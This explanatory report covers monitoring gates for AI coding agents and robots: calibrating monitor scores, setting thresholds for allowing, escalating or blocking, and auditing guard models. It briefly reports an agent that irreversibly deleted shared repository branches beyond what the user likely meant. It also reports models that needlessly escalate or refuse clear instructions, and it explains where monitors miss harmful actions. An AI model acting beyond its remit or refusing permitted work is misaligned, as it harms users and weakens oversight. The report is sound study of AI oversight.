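# Making AI oversight more cautious when its monitor is miscalibrated

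## What a monitoring gate does and what calibration means

A monitor now often checks AI systems that act on their own, such as coding agents that run commands on a programmer's computer. The monitor is a model or classifier that reads an item, which is something the system received, wrote or is about to do, and returns a score, which is a probability that the item is harmful. A gate then uses the score to allow the item, block it, or escalate it, which means leaving the decision to a person or a stronger monitor.

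All this assumes that the scores match how often actions turn out to be harmful. Suppose a monitor gives a score of 0.01 to actions of which one in twenty is harmful. A gate that allows everything up to 0.01 then takes five times the risk that its builder intended. Builders can measure such errors on labelled examples, which raises the question of whether the gate should automatically escalate more when the probabilities are off, and whether the size of the error can determine how much more. The answer isn't obvious, because scores can be too high as well as too low. A monitor that doubles every probability of harm already makes its gate too cautious, and a builder who knew this would correct the scores and escalate less.

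### From a command to a decision

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the gate in the company's coding agent, describes a real case. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and the deletion was irreversible.

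Suppose a monitor scores that command before it is run, using the user's request and the command itself, and returns, say, 0.03. The gate compares this score with two cut-offs, perhaps 0.01 and 0.8. It would run the command if the score were below the lower cut-off and refuse if it were above the upper one. Because 0.03 falls between them, the gate holds the command and asks the user whether to delete the shared branches too. Where the cut-offs belong depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. OpenAI's guidance for developers divides actions in much the same way. It recommends denying those that are out of scope, pausing ambiguous or high-risk ones for a person's approval, and refusing if the review times out.

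A gate does not need a score. A short script in Anthropic's documentation denies any command containing "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it. In the example given there, the script blocks a command that would only have deleted a temporary build folder. Such a rule is predictable, but it treats a disposable folder and a year's work alike. Claude Code therefore uses both fixed rules and a classifier. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, rules that deny a command or ask the user take effect first, and the classifier evaluates other calls.

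Most actions that go through a working gate are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the gate in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A second agent reviews any request to act outside a sandbox (a closed-off area of the machine). In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

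Neither company describes a gate that acts on a probability. Claude Code's classifier outputs yes or no. An early version of the Codex reviewer came closer. The code change *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, from March 2026, had the reviewer rate each action's risk from 0 to 100 and approved actions rated below 80. But the code uses 80 as the line between medium and high risk, not as a prediction that 80 in 100 such actions do harm. Later versions report separate fields for risk, authorisation, outcome and rationale, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026).

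A probability is often still available. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, studied guard models, which are monitors built on a language model. These models answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". The model computes a number for each candidate word, and the numbers for the two answers can be rescaled to add up to one, which gives a score. This calculation does not ensure that the score matches how often items with that score are harmful.

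Escalation only helps if the human reviewer catches the dangerous action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and met one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product, and people may be less careful with someone else's code, so the gap could well be smaller among engineers guarding their own systems. The decline within a session is more troubling for anyone who wants a gate to escalate more, because each extra prompt may make review of the next one less reliable.

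### Calibration and ranking

A monitor is calibrated when its scores match how often items are harmful, so that 10% of the items it scores 0.1 are harmful, and 90% of the items it scores 0.9. Calibration is a property of groups of items, so a calibrated monitor can still score an action that wipes a database at 0.001, provided that 999 of every 1,000 actions with that score are harmless.

Calibration is useful because it lets a gate treat the scores as probabilities without correcting them. In *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, Simeone (2026) proves a version of this. If the predictor is calibrated, choosing whatever has the best expected outcome according to its probabilities is the best policy for anyone who sees only those probabilities. The expected outcome calculated from the probabilities also matches the actual outcome on average. The restriction to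 someone who sees only the probabilities is important because the scores may leave out nearly everything worth knowing about the item.

A monitor can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. Suppose a company's agents attempt 100,000 actions a day, of which 200 are harmful. The base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, is then 0.002. If the monitor ignores its input and gives every action a score of 0.002, it is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 0.2% of the actions with that score are harmful. But the gate has to treat all actions alike, so each day it either lets all 200 harmful ones through or sends all 100,000 actions to reviewers. Simeone uses the same construction to distinguish calibration from accuracy.

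This monitor lacks discrimination, the ability to rank harmful items above harmless ones. A monitor can also discriminate well and still be miscalibrated. For example, another monitor might give 0.009 to each of the 200 harmful actions and 0.001 to each of the 99,800 harmless ones. Any cut-off between the two values would separate the groups completely. But the probabilities are badly wrong, since every action scored 0.009 is harmful. A gate that allows everything below 0.01 would let all 200 harmful actions through.

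Real monitors show a milder form of this split. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models. One of them, WildGuard, reached an F1 score of 92.8% on a set of jailbreak prompts (inputs written to get around a model's safety training). F1 combines the share of harmful items that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Yet WildGuard's expected calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right, was 34.9 percentage points. F1 is calculated from yes-or-no verdicts at one cut-off, so it is only indirect evidence about ranking. These are also open models from 2024, so their exact figures are weak evidence about current monitors. Still, a builder who looked only at the F1 score would not have known that the probabilities were badly calibrated.

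Whether correcting the probabilities helps depends on which of the two properties is at fault. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies classifiers that can decline to answer. It points out that if a system accepts a fixed share of items, a correction that keeps their scores in the same order cannot change which items it accepts. In the paper's image-classification experiments, a standard correction reduced calibration error but left the quality of the selection largely unchanged.

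A gate with fixed cut-offs is different because correcting the scores can move items across a cut-off. For the monitor that scores everything 0.009 or 0.001, mapping the higher score to 1 and the lower to 0 would fully repair the gate. The monitor that scores everything 0.002 has zero calibration error, so there is nothing to correct, and no adjustment based on that error would reveal that anything was wrong.

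In this report, "calibration" always means agreement between scores and frequencies. The word has a different meaning in papers on conformal methods, which set a threshold that bounds an error rate without trusting the scores as probabilities. There, calibrating means choosing the threshold using held-out labelled examples, called the "calibration set". A threshold can be calibrated in this sense even when the scores are very poor as probabilities.

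### The example's traffic

The invented company needs a more realistic monitor than the two extremes above. Suppose that its 100,000 daily actions receive scores as follows.

| Score | Actions a day | Mean score | Harmful actions if calibrated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 0.002 | 95,000 | 0.0005 | 47.5 |
| 0.002 to 0.01 | 3,000 | 0.005 | 15 |
| 0.01 to 0.8 | 1,900 | 0.025 | 47.5 |
| Above 0.8 (all above 0.81) | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |
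| All | 100,000 | 0.002 | 200 |

The last column is the number of actions multiplied by the mean score. Some values include halves because they are daily averages. The column sums to 200, the true number of harmful actions, as it must if the monitor is calibrated. A matching total is a weak check of calibration, though, because a monitor could also reach the right total with scores that are too low in one range and too high in another.

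This monitor ranks actions fairly well. A randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 87% of the time, even if the order within each range is no better than chance. The monitor that gives every action 0.002 ties every such pair, so its scores don't help identify the harmful action.

Almost a quarter of the harmful actions are still in the lowest range, among 95,000 that look safe. Some of them will be confident misses, which are harmful actions with a score near zero. A calibrated monitor can have such misses, since 47.5 harmful actions in 95,000 is exactly the one in 2,000 that the mean score implies. This low rate also makes the range slow to check, because a reviewer who labelled 2,000 of these actions at random would expect to find one harmful action.

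A gate's coverage is the share of items it decides without escalating, and its selective risk is the error rate among those items. (Rabanser and Papernot report selective accuracy, the complement of selective risk.) With cut-offs at 0.01 and 0.8, the company's gate escalates 1,900 of 100,000 actions and decides the other 98,100, so its coverage is 98.1%. It is expected to allow 62.5 harmful actions and block 10 harmless ones. These 72.5 expected errors give a selective risk of about 0.07%.

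Nearly a third of all harmful actions went through, even though that figure sounds excellent. A gate that allowed everything would have a selective risk of only 0.2%. When harm is this rare, the error rate over all decisions is small almost regardless of what the gate does. That rate also gives a needlessly blocked command the same weight as a leaked password. "Coverage" has a second meaning in Simeone and the conformal literature, where it is the probability that a set of candidate answers contains the true one.

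### Three routes to automatic caution

A gate is more cautious when it escalates or blocks more readily instead of allowing. Its caution can rise automatically in response to a measured error in the monitor's scores. The builder compares scores with outcomes on labelled data and finds, for example, that scores near 0.01 are too low. A formula then moves the cut-off by an amount that depends on the gap between scores and outcomes. The opening question is mainly about this method.

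Caution can also rise when there is too little labelled data to rule out an error, even if nobody has found one. Anthropic tested its Claude Code gate on only 52 real dangerous actions, and the gate missed 17% of them. A standard 95% interval for the true miss rate would then run from roughly 9% to 30%. A rule of this type guards against the high end of that range, and it becomes less cautious as labels accumulate, even if the monitor never changes.

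A gate can also tighten when a later review or an incident reveals that it allowed harmful actions. This requires someone to find out afterwards which of its decisions were wrong. Codex has a mechanism that looks similar, which interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. But those denials may be correct, so the mechanism responds to an agent that repeatedly attempts actions the gate denies, rather than to the gate's own mistakes.

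## Setting the thresholds for allowing, escalating and blocking

The company's gate allows actions that score below 0.01 and blocks those above 0.8. If the scores are calibrated, the right cut-offs depend only on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how much effort a review takes. Any adjustment for miscalibration has to start from the cut-offs that would be right for calibrated scores.

### Chow's reject option

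Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an item instead of classifying it. Suppose every wrong classification carries a penalty of 1 and every rejection a penalty of c. If the more likely class has probability p, choosing it has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so rejecting has the lower expected penalty whenever 1 − p is greater than c.

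With two classes, harmful and harmless, and c = 0.2, the classifier labels an item harmful if the probability of harm is above 0.8 and harmless if it is below 0.2. It rejects everything in between. If c is 0.5 or more, it never rejects, because the more likely class is wrong at most half the time.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule does not need exact probabilities. With c = 0.2, a score of 0.88 leads to the same decision as a score of 0.96. A wrong score therefore changes the decision only if the error moves an item across a threshold.

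Chow's thresholds are symmetrical because he weights both kinds of error equally. Equal weights don't suit a monitoring gate, where allowing a harmful action is usually much worse than blocking a harmless one.

### Six losses and two thresholds

The computer scientist Yiyu Yao's three-way decision model removes the symmetry by giving a separate cost to each of the six combinations of three decisions (accept, defer and reject) and two possible truths. *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets* (Liu, Yao and Li, 2011) applies the model to oil exploration, where a company can invest in a field, leave it alone or pay for further analysis. Suppose the six costs for the invented company are as follows.

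| Decision | Action is harmless | Action is harmful |
|---|---:|---:|
| Allow | 0 | 100 |
| Escalate | 1 | 1 |
| Block | 5 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful. Allowing it has an expected cost of 100p, and blocking it has an expected cost of 5(1 − p). Escalating costs 1 either way, on the assumption that the reviewer always decides correctly. The gate should choose whichever is cheapest:

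- Allowing is cheaper than escalating when 100p < 1, so when p is below 0.01.
- Blocking is cheaper than escalating when 5(1 − p) < 1, so when p is above 0.8.

The branch-deletion command from the first section scored 0.03. The expected loss is 3 for allowing it, 4.85 for blocking it and 1 for escalating it, so the gate escalates it.

Yao's formulas do the same for any six costs. Write a, e and b for the costs of allowing, escalating and blocking, with a subscript 0 if the action is harmless and 1 if it is harmful. The thresholds on the probability of harm are then

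$$\text{lower} = \frac{e_0 - a_0}{(e_0 - a_0) + (a_1 - e_1)} = \frac{1}{1 + 99} = 0.01$$

$$\text{upper} = \frac{b_0 - e_0}{(b_0 - e_0) + (e_1 - b_1)} = \frac{4}{4 + 1} = 0.8$$

Yao's formulas for the thresholds use the probability that an item belongs in the accepted class, which here means harmless, so as published they would give 0.99 and 0.2.

Escalation is useful only if the lower threshold is below the upper one. In the example, this holds as long as a review costs less than about 4.76. Above that, the gate should never escalate, and a single cut-off separates allowing from blocking. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) gives the formula for this two-way case, which puts the cut-off at 5/(5 + 100), or about 0.048.

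On the company's daily traffic, the three-way gate allows 62.5 harmful actions at a cost of 6,250, escalates 1,900 actions at a cost of 1,900, and blocks 10 harmless ones at a cost of 50. The total cost is 8,200. Ferrer recommends dividing this kind of total by the cost of the best policy that ignores its input. Here that policy is to allow everything, which costs 20,000 a day, so the ratio is 0.41. A ratio above 1 would mean the company was better off without the monitor.

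The assumption about the reviewer matters a lot. Suppose the reviewer approves every harmless action but misses half of the harmful ones. Escalating a harmful action then costs 51 on average instead of 1. The lower threshold rises to 0.02 and the upper one falls to about 0.07, so the gate escalates a much narrower range of scores. If the reviewer catches less than 21% of harmful actions, the thresholds cross and escalation is never worth its price. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. With reviewers like that, this company should allow or block and never ask. (The fixed cost of 1 also ignores reviewer workload, which grows with every escalation.)

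### Small errors near the lower threshold

With a perfect reviewer, the lower threshold is the cost of a review divided by the cost of allowing a harmful action. If allowing a harmful action cost 1,000 instead of 100, the lower threshold would be 0.001, and at 10,000 it would be 0.0001. The upper threshold would stay at 0.8 because it depends only on the costs of reviewing and of blocking harmless work.

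Severe harms therefore push the allow threshold close to zero, where even a tiny error in probability is large compared with the threshold. If the threshold is 0.01 and every score is too low by 0.01, the gate allows actions whose true probability of harm is almost 0.02, twice the intended limit. Allowing such an action has an expected loss of nearly 2, compared with 1 for a review.

At the upper threshold the same error hardly matters. The gate can escalate actions that it should block, but each of these mistakes wastes at most 0.05. The company's traffic has none of them, because every action the gate should block scores above 0.81 when the monitor is calibrated. By contrast, the 1,900 escalated actions have a mean score of 0.025, so at least half of them must score below 0.04, near the lower threshold.

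DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove a general version of this result for a gate that either acts or escalates. A constant bias in the probabilities has the same effect as moving the threshold by that amount, and the expected loss rises with the size of the bias in either direction. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is also no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class to compensate. How to adjust the company's thresholds for a measured error is a separate question, but most of the benefit would have to come from adjusting the lower threshold.

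### A gate that computes its decisions from costs

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, tested this approach on robots that take instructions in ordinary language. The gate distinguishes four conditions. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible (the robot lacks an object or ability that it needs) or unsafe. The robot can execute the instruction, ask a question or refuse, and Derner assigned these costs:

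| Decision | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

CATWAY estimates a probability for each condition and picks the decision with the lowest expected loss. If an instruction is 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be unsafe, the expected loss is 2 for executing it, 1.1 for asking and 3.6 for refusing, so the robot asks. When those are the only two possible conditions, the robot executes if the probability of "unsafe" is below 1/19, or about 0.05, and refuses if it is above 0.6. The loss for asking is 1 if the instruction is clear and 2 if it is unsafe, a small allowance for an imperfect reviewer, who may insist and talk the robot into executing it.

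A language model classifies each instruction ten times, which gives a vote, and then rates its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. A logistic regression combines the vote and the ratings into the probabilities. Derner fitted the regression on 432 labelled household instructions, then tested it unchanged on other household instructions, two new settings (a production cell and a delivery robot) and an outside smart-home benchmark called TRUST-NAV. Derner used three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step.

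On the household instructions, CATWAY's mean loss was 0.28 per item. The same models had a mean loss of 0.83 when asked directly for a decision, 0.82 when they wrote the robot's plan unguarded, and 0.57 when the prompt stated the table of losses. CATWAY had a significantly lower loss than these alternatives in all 18 household comparisons, but in only 9 of 18 in the new settings and 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV.

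CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the models, but the prompt that stated the costs let through only five in 852 attempts, and several simpler gates let through none. CATWAY was also more cautious with harmless requests, executing 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the direct prompt.

CATWAY had an advantage in this comparison because the prompted models saw no labelled examples. Outside the household setting, two simpler gates fitted on the same labels did about as well as CATWAY. Derner also chose which family of designs to consider after seeing test results, and no robot carried out any of the plans. The results are decent evidence that using labelled data and explicit costs works better than asking a small model for a verdict, but much weaker evidence for CATWAY's particular way of combining the scores.

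### When the score is too coarse

A gate that used only the ten-sample vote went wrong. The models' votes were unanimous on 74% to 98% of the household instructions used for fitting. Ten votes for "clear" don't justify complete certainty, so the vote-only gate adds a small constant, v, to the count for each of the four conditions. After a unanimous vote for "clear", that condition has a probability of (10 + v)/(10 + 4v) and each of the others has v/(10 + 4v).

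With these probabilities, the cost table gives executing an average cost of 28v/(10 + 4v) and asking a cost of 1. Executing has the lower average cost only if v is less than 5/12, or about 0.417. Every instruction with a unanimous "clear" vote gets the same probabilities, so the gate executes all of them or none of them. The three regions therefore reduce to a fixed lookup from the model's answer to a decision, and calibration can only change which lookup is used.

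Two of the six model configurations had fitted constants above 5/12 (0.447 and 0.562), and their vote-only gates never executed a clear instruction on any test set. For Gemma 4 without reasoning, this caution made some sense on household instructions, where 38 of its 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. In the new settings, all 42 such votes were right, but the gate still asked every time. Its mean loss there was 0.271, which a constant of 0.398 would have cut to 0.039. CATWAY avoids this problem because the graded ratings separate instructions with identical votes.

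The company would have a harder version of the same problem. Suppose its monitor asked a model ten times whether an action was harmful and added a constant to the count for each of the two answers. With a common choice of constant, 0.5, ten votes for "harmless" would give a score of 0.045, which is above 0.01, so the gate would escalate even the actions that the model called harmless every time. With a constant below about 0.102, it would allow all of those actions. Ten votes are too few to distinguish a risk of 1 in 50 from a risk of 1 in 5,000.

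### Telling the model the costs

A simpler approach would be to tell the AI system how bad different mistakes are and let it decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight language models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations, loan approvals and which comments people would call toxic. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a human. The prompt included a hint with a stated accuracy, so the researchers could measure how accurate a prediction had to be before the model acted on it at least half the time.

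This implicit threshold varied widely between models. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B it was over 100%, meaning that the fitted trend predicted escalation more than half the time even for perfect predictions. Model size, model family and self-confidence did not predict the threshold. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, behaved as if it were right 97% of the time, far above its real accuracy, yet its implicit threshold was also over 100%.

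DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating. The right policy was therefore to act only when accuracy was at least 75%. The table gives the share of decisions that matched this policy.

| Model | No costs stated | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

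Stating the costs helped Qwen very little unless it could also reason at length. Even the best combination got about one decision in eight wrong, and that was at a cost ratio much lower than the company's 100 to 1.

Newer models may be better at this. Derner tested three small models that were available in November 2026. When the models reasoned first, the results from the prompt that stated the costs did not differ significantly from CATWAY's for any of them outside the household setting. That prompt needed one model response per decision, while CATWAY needed eleven.

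Training can teach a model to apply the cost rule, but the model still needs a reliable probability. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to read the stated accuracy, compute the expected cost and compare it with the cost of escalating. It then made the right choice almost every time, including on a film-recommendation task absent from its training data. When they removed the stated accuracy, the model supplied its own, usually too high, and only 48% to 68% of its decisions at the 4-to-1 ratio were right.

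A separate gate also lets the company change its thresholds without retraining or re-prompting anything. If it decides that a leak is worse than it thought, it can change one number and recompute every threshold.

### If the costs are guesses

Liu, Yao and Li call estimating the losses a main difficulty in applying the three-way model. The builder needs only the ratios between losses, since doubling every loss leaves both thresholds unchanged. But the ratios are still guesses, because nobody knows, for example, that the loss from a harmful action is exactly 100 times the loss from a review.

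A bad guess may cost less than one would expect. Suppose the company isn't sure whether a harmful action costs 100 or 500. The lower threshold is 0.01 in the first case and 0.002 in the second. With the lower cut-off, the gate also escalates the 3,000 daily actions that score between 0.002 and 0.01, and 15 of these are harmful. The total daily costs, if the scores are calibrated, are:

| True cost of a harmful action | Cut-off at 0.01 | Cut-off at 0.002 |
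|---|---:|---:|
| 100 | 8,200 | 9,700 |
| 500 | 33,200 | 28,700 |

If the company overestimates the harm by a factor of five, its costs rise by 18%. If it underestimates the harm by the same factor, they rise by 16%. The increase is small because the two gates handle only 3,000 actions differently. Both allow the 47.5 harmful actions in the lowest range, which account for most of the cost either way.

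How many actions the company has to review depends on the traffic. If a harmful action cost 2,000, the threshold would be 0.0005, which is the mean score in that lowest range, so the company might have to review tens of thousands of actions a day. A builder who is unsure of the costs can give each one a range and calculate the resulting range of thresholds, as *Decision-theoretic rough sets based on time-dependent loss function* (Lang and Cai, 2015) does. For example, if a harmful action costs between 50 and 500 and a review costs between 0.5 and 2, the lower threshold could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.04.

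Thresholds can also be set without first specifying how bad each kind of error is. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) limits how often a classifier may abstain and chooses thresholds within those limits. A company with enough reviewers to check 1,900 actions a day could use this method and might well get a lower threshold of 0.01. But allowing everything below 0.01 only makes sense if allowing a harmful action is about 100 times as bad as having to review an action, so the company should still check whether it believes that.

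## Measuring and correcting the monitor's calibration error

The company chose its cut-offs of 0.01 and 0.8 on the assumption that the monitor is calibrated. To check this, the company has to investigate some actions and label each one harmful or harmless. Suppose it draws a random sample from each score range and gets these results.

| Score | Actions a day | Mean score | Labelled | Harmful | Observed rate | Gap |
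|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 0.002 | 95,000 | 0.0005 | 2,000 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 0.002 to 0.01 | 3,000 | 0.005 | 1,000 | 15 | 0.015 | +0.010 |
| 0.01 to 0.8 | 1,900 | 0.025 | 1,000 | 25 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 100 | 0.9 | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

Actions scored between 0.002 and 0.01 are harmful three times as often as their scores imply, while actions scored above 0.8 are harmful less often than their scores imply. If the samples are representative, the lower range contains about 45 harmful actions a day instead of 15, and the upper range contains about 60 instead of 90. The errors cancel in the daily total, which is still 200.

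### ECE and MCE

Two numbers commonly summarise such a table. For each score range b, let s be the mean score, r the observed share of harmful actions, and w the share of all actions that fall in the range. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest one:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b w_b\,|r_b - s_b| \qquad\qquad \text{MCE} = \max_b |r_b - s_b|$$

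The company's ECE is 0.03 × 0.010 + 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0006, and its MCE is 0.3. The weights have to be each range's share of the traffic, because the company deliberately labelled a larger share of the high-scoring actions. Weighting the ranges by number of labels would give an ECE of 0.0098, about 16 times too high.

Both formulas drop the sign of the gap, which a gate needs. Audits of guard models often lose it even earlier because they measure confidence in the predicted label instead of the probability of harm, as Liu and colleagues do in their definition of ECE. Under this definition, an action scored 0.005 counts as "harmless" with 99.5% confidence, and the company's monitor is overconfident in both of the bad ranges. It is 99.5% confident but 98.5% correct in the first, which calls for more caution, and 90% confident but 60% correct in the second, which calls for less. A builder should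 therefore compute the gaps from the harm scores themselves and keep their signs.

### How far to trust the estimate

ECE depends on where the builder draws the boundaries between ranges. If the company put all its actions into one range, its ECE would be zero, because the mean score and the observed rate are both 0.002. Merging ranges never raises the ECE, and lowers it whenever errors in opposite directions cancel. Liu and colleagues used 15 ranges of equal width, a common choice. The first would run from 0 to 0.067 and hold over 98% of the company's traffic, and the gap of 0.010 just below the cut-off would shrink to about 0.0003. For a gate, it makes more sense to put boundaries at the cut-offs and use narrow ranges near them.

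Narrow ranges contain fewer labels, though, and that biases the ECE upwards. If the company had labelled only 100 actions between 0.002 and 0.01, the observed rate could only have been 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. All of these are at least 0.005 away from the mean score, so even a perfectly calibrated monitor would have shown a gap as large as the score. The effect is less obvious in other ranges, but when a calibrated monitor gives 25 items a score of 0.5, chance alone still produces an average gap of about 0.08. It takes 2,500 items to reduce that to 0.008. Because ECE uses absolute values, these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. Chance inflates MCE even more, because MCE is the largest gap in any range.

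A builder can check for this bias by simulating outcomes as if every score were correct, computing the ECE with the same ranges and number of labels, and repeating this many times. Only the part of the real ECE that exceeds the simulated values is evidence of miscalibration.

The choice of data can matter more than either of these. Liu and colleagues tested guard models on chatbots' responses to jailbreak prompts. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 39.1% on responses from GPT-3.5 and 0.0% on those from GPT-4, whose responses were mostly clear, easily classified refusals. An average over both would mainly reflect how many responses came from each chatbot. The company should label traffic from its own agents and check calibration separately for each kind of action, partly because a low pooled ECE can hide confident misses.

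A confidence interval for a single range is more useful than either summary. If k of n labelled actions are harmful, so that the observed rate r is k/n, the Wilson interval for the true rate is

$$\frac{r + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 15 harmful actions in 1,000, it runs from 0.009 to 0.025. Subtracting the mean score of 0.005 gives a gap between 0.004 and 0.020. The company can therefore be fairly sure that these scores are too low, but slightly less sure that the true rate is above its cut-off of 0.01. If it wants all four intervals to hold at once with 95% confidence, it can use 98.75% for each, which widens this one to between 0.008 and 0.028.

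In the lowest range, even with twice as many labels, finding one harmful action in 2,000 gives an interval from 0.0001 to 0.0028, or 8 to 269 harmful actions a day.

These intervals also assume that the labels are correct. If reviewers wrongly marked 1% of harmless actions as harmful, they would add about 10 false cases to a sample of 1,000. That would account for the entire excess the company found between 0.002 and 0.01, where it expected 5 harmful actions and counted 15. When harm is rare, it is worth having a second person check every action labelled harmful.

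### Why ECE is a poor guide to decisions

The company's two errors each add 0.0003 to the ECE, but one wastes 15 times as much as the other. For scores between 0.002 and 0.01, the gate allows 3,000 actions a day, of which 45 are harmful, at a cost of 4,500. Reviewing them would cost 3,000, so the error wastes 1,500. For scores above 0.8, the gate blocks 100 actions a day, of which 40 are harmless, at a cost of 200. Reviewing them would cost 100, so the error wastes 100. If the true rate of harmful actions in the lower range had been 0.009, the error there would have cost nothing, because allowing the actions would still have been cheaper than reviewing them.

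Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give a formula for this loss. When the score and the true rate r are on opposite sides of the threshold t, the expected loss per item is

$$U\,|r - t|$$

where U measures how much is at stake in the choice. For the company, U is 1 + 99 = 100 at the lower threshold and 4 + 1 = 5 at the upper one (the denominators of the threshold formulas in the previous section). The loss per action is thus 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 in one range and 5 × 0.2 = 1 in the other. Multiplied by 3,000 and 100 actions, these give the same 1,500 and 100.

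Hu and Wu (2024) turn the same idea into a general measure in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the rest, when the true frequencies are 20% and 80%. The ECE is 0.2. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not would make the same choices if the forecasts were correct, so they lose nothing from the miscalibration.

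To compute the loss for one decision problem, Hu and Wu replace every prediction with the true frequency for that prediction and see how much the average payoff improves. The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest such improvement over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that

$$\text{ECE}^2 \le \text{CDL} \le 2\,\text{ECE}$$

so CDL can be far smaller than ECE. The reason is that a given threshold falls near only a few of the predictions. Take 100 equally common predictions, from 0.01 to 1, each wrong by 0.1. The ECE is 0.1, but only predictions within 0.1 of the umbrella threshold can lead to a wrong choice, and the average loss is at most about 0.02.

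The upper bound shows that a low ECE doesn't guarantee a small loss. With a worst loss of 100 per action and 100,000 actions a day, an ECE of 0.0006 guarantees only that miscalibration costs the company less than 12,000 a day, a limit higher than the gate's total costs. To find the actual figure, 1,600, the company has to use its own thresholds. CDL's maximum over all decision problems is more useful to someone who publishes a monitor without knowing who will use it.

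ECE can also change sharply when forecasts barely change. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. The ECE is 50.01%, but rounding both forecasts to 50% would reduce it to zero. A rule that set a gate's caution from the ECE could therefore swing between extremes after a change in rounding.

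Smooth measures avoid this jump. One of them, the distance to calibration, is the average amount by which predictions would have to move to become calibrated, and here it is only about 0.01%. However, the person with the umbrella threshold at 50% is still wrong every day, so a small smooth error doesn't make it safe to act on the predictions. Hartline and colleagues show that if the distance to calibration is ε, adding carefully chosen random noise to the predictions makes the ECE and CDL at most of order √ε. No method that adjusts the predictions without seeing outcomes can guarantee a better rate. This guarantee is weak for a gate with a low threshold, because a distance of 0.0001 only guarantees an error of order 0.01, which is as large as the company's cut-off.

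### Audits of real monitors

Liu and colleagues (2024) audited nine guard models across twelve benchmarks and found poor calibration in nearly all cases. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for classifying prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for classifying responses (MD-Judge). ECE also varied widely between datasets. The original Llama Guard's was 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another.

That second set, from HarmBench, contains only harmful prompts, so the only possible error on it is a score that is too low. On other data, most of the models that Liu and colleagues checked for this tendency also called harmful items safe more often than they called safe items harmful. On one mixed set of prompts, Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the safe ones.

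Newer models do somewhat better. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared their own guard model, LLaDA-Guard, with twelve others on seven datasets. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first when told that the text is safe and then when told that it is unsafe. Its score is the difference between the two results, rather than a directly predicted verdict. The table shows averages for some of the models. The last column is the log loss, which penalises confident mistakes especially heavily.

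| Guard model | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 1.69 |
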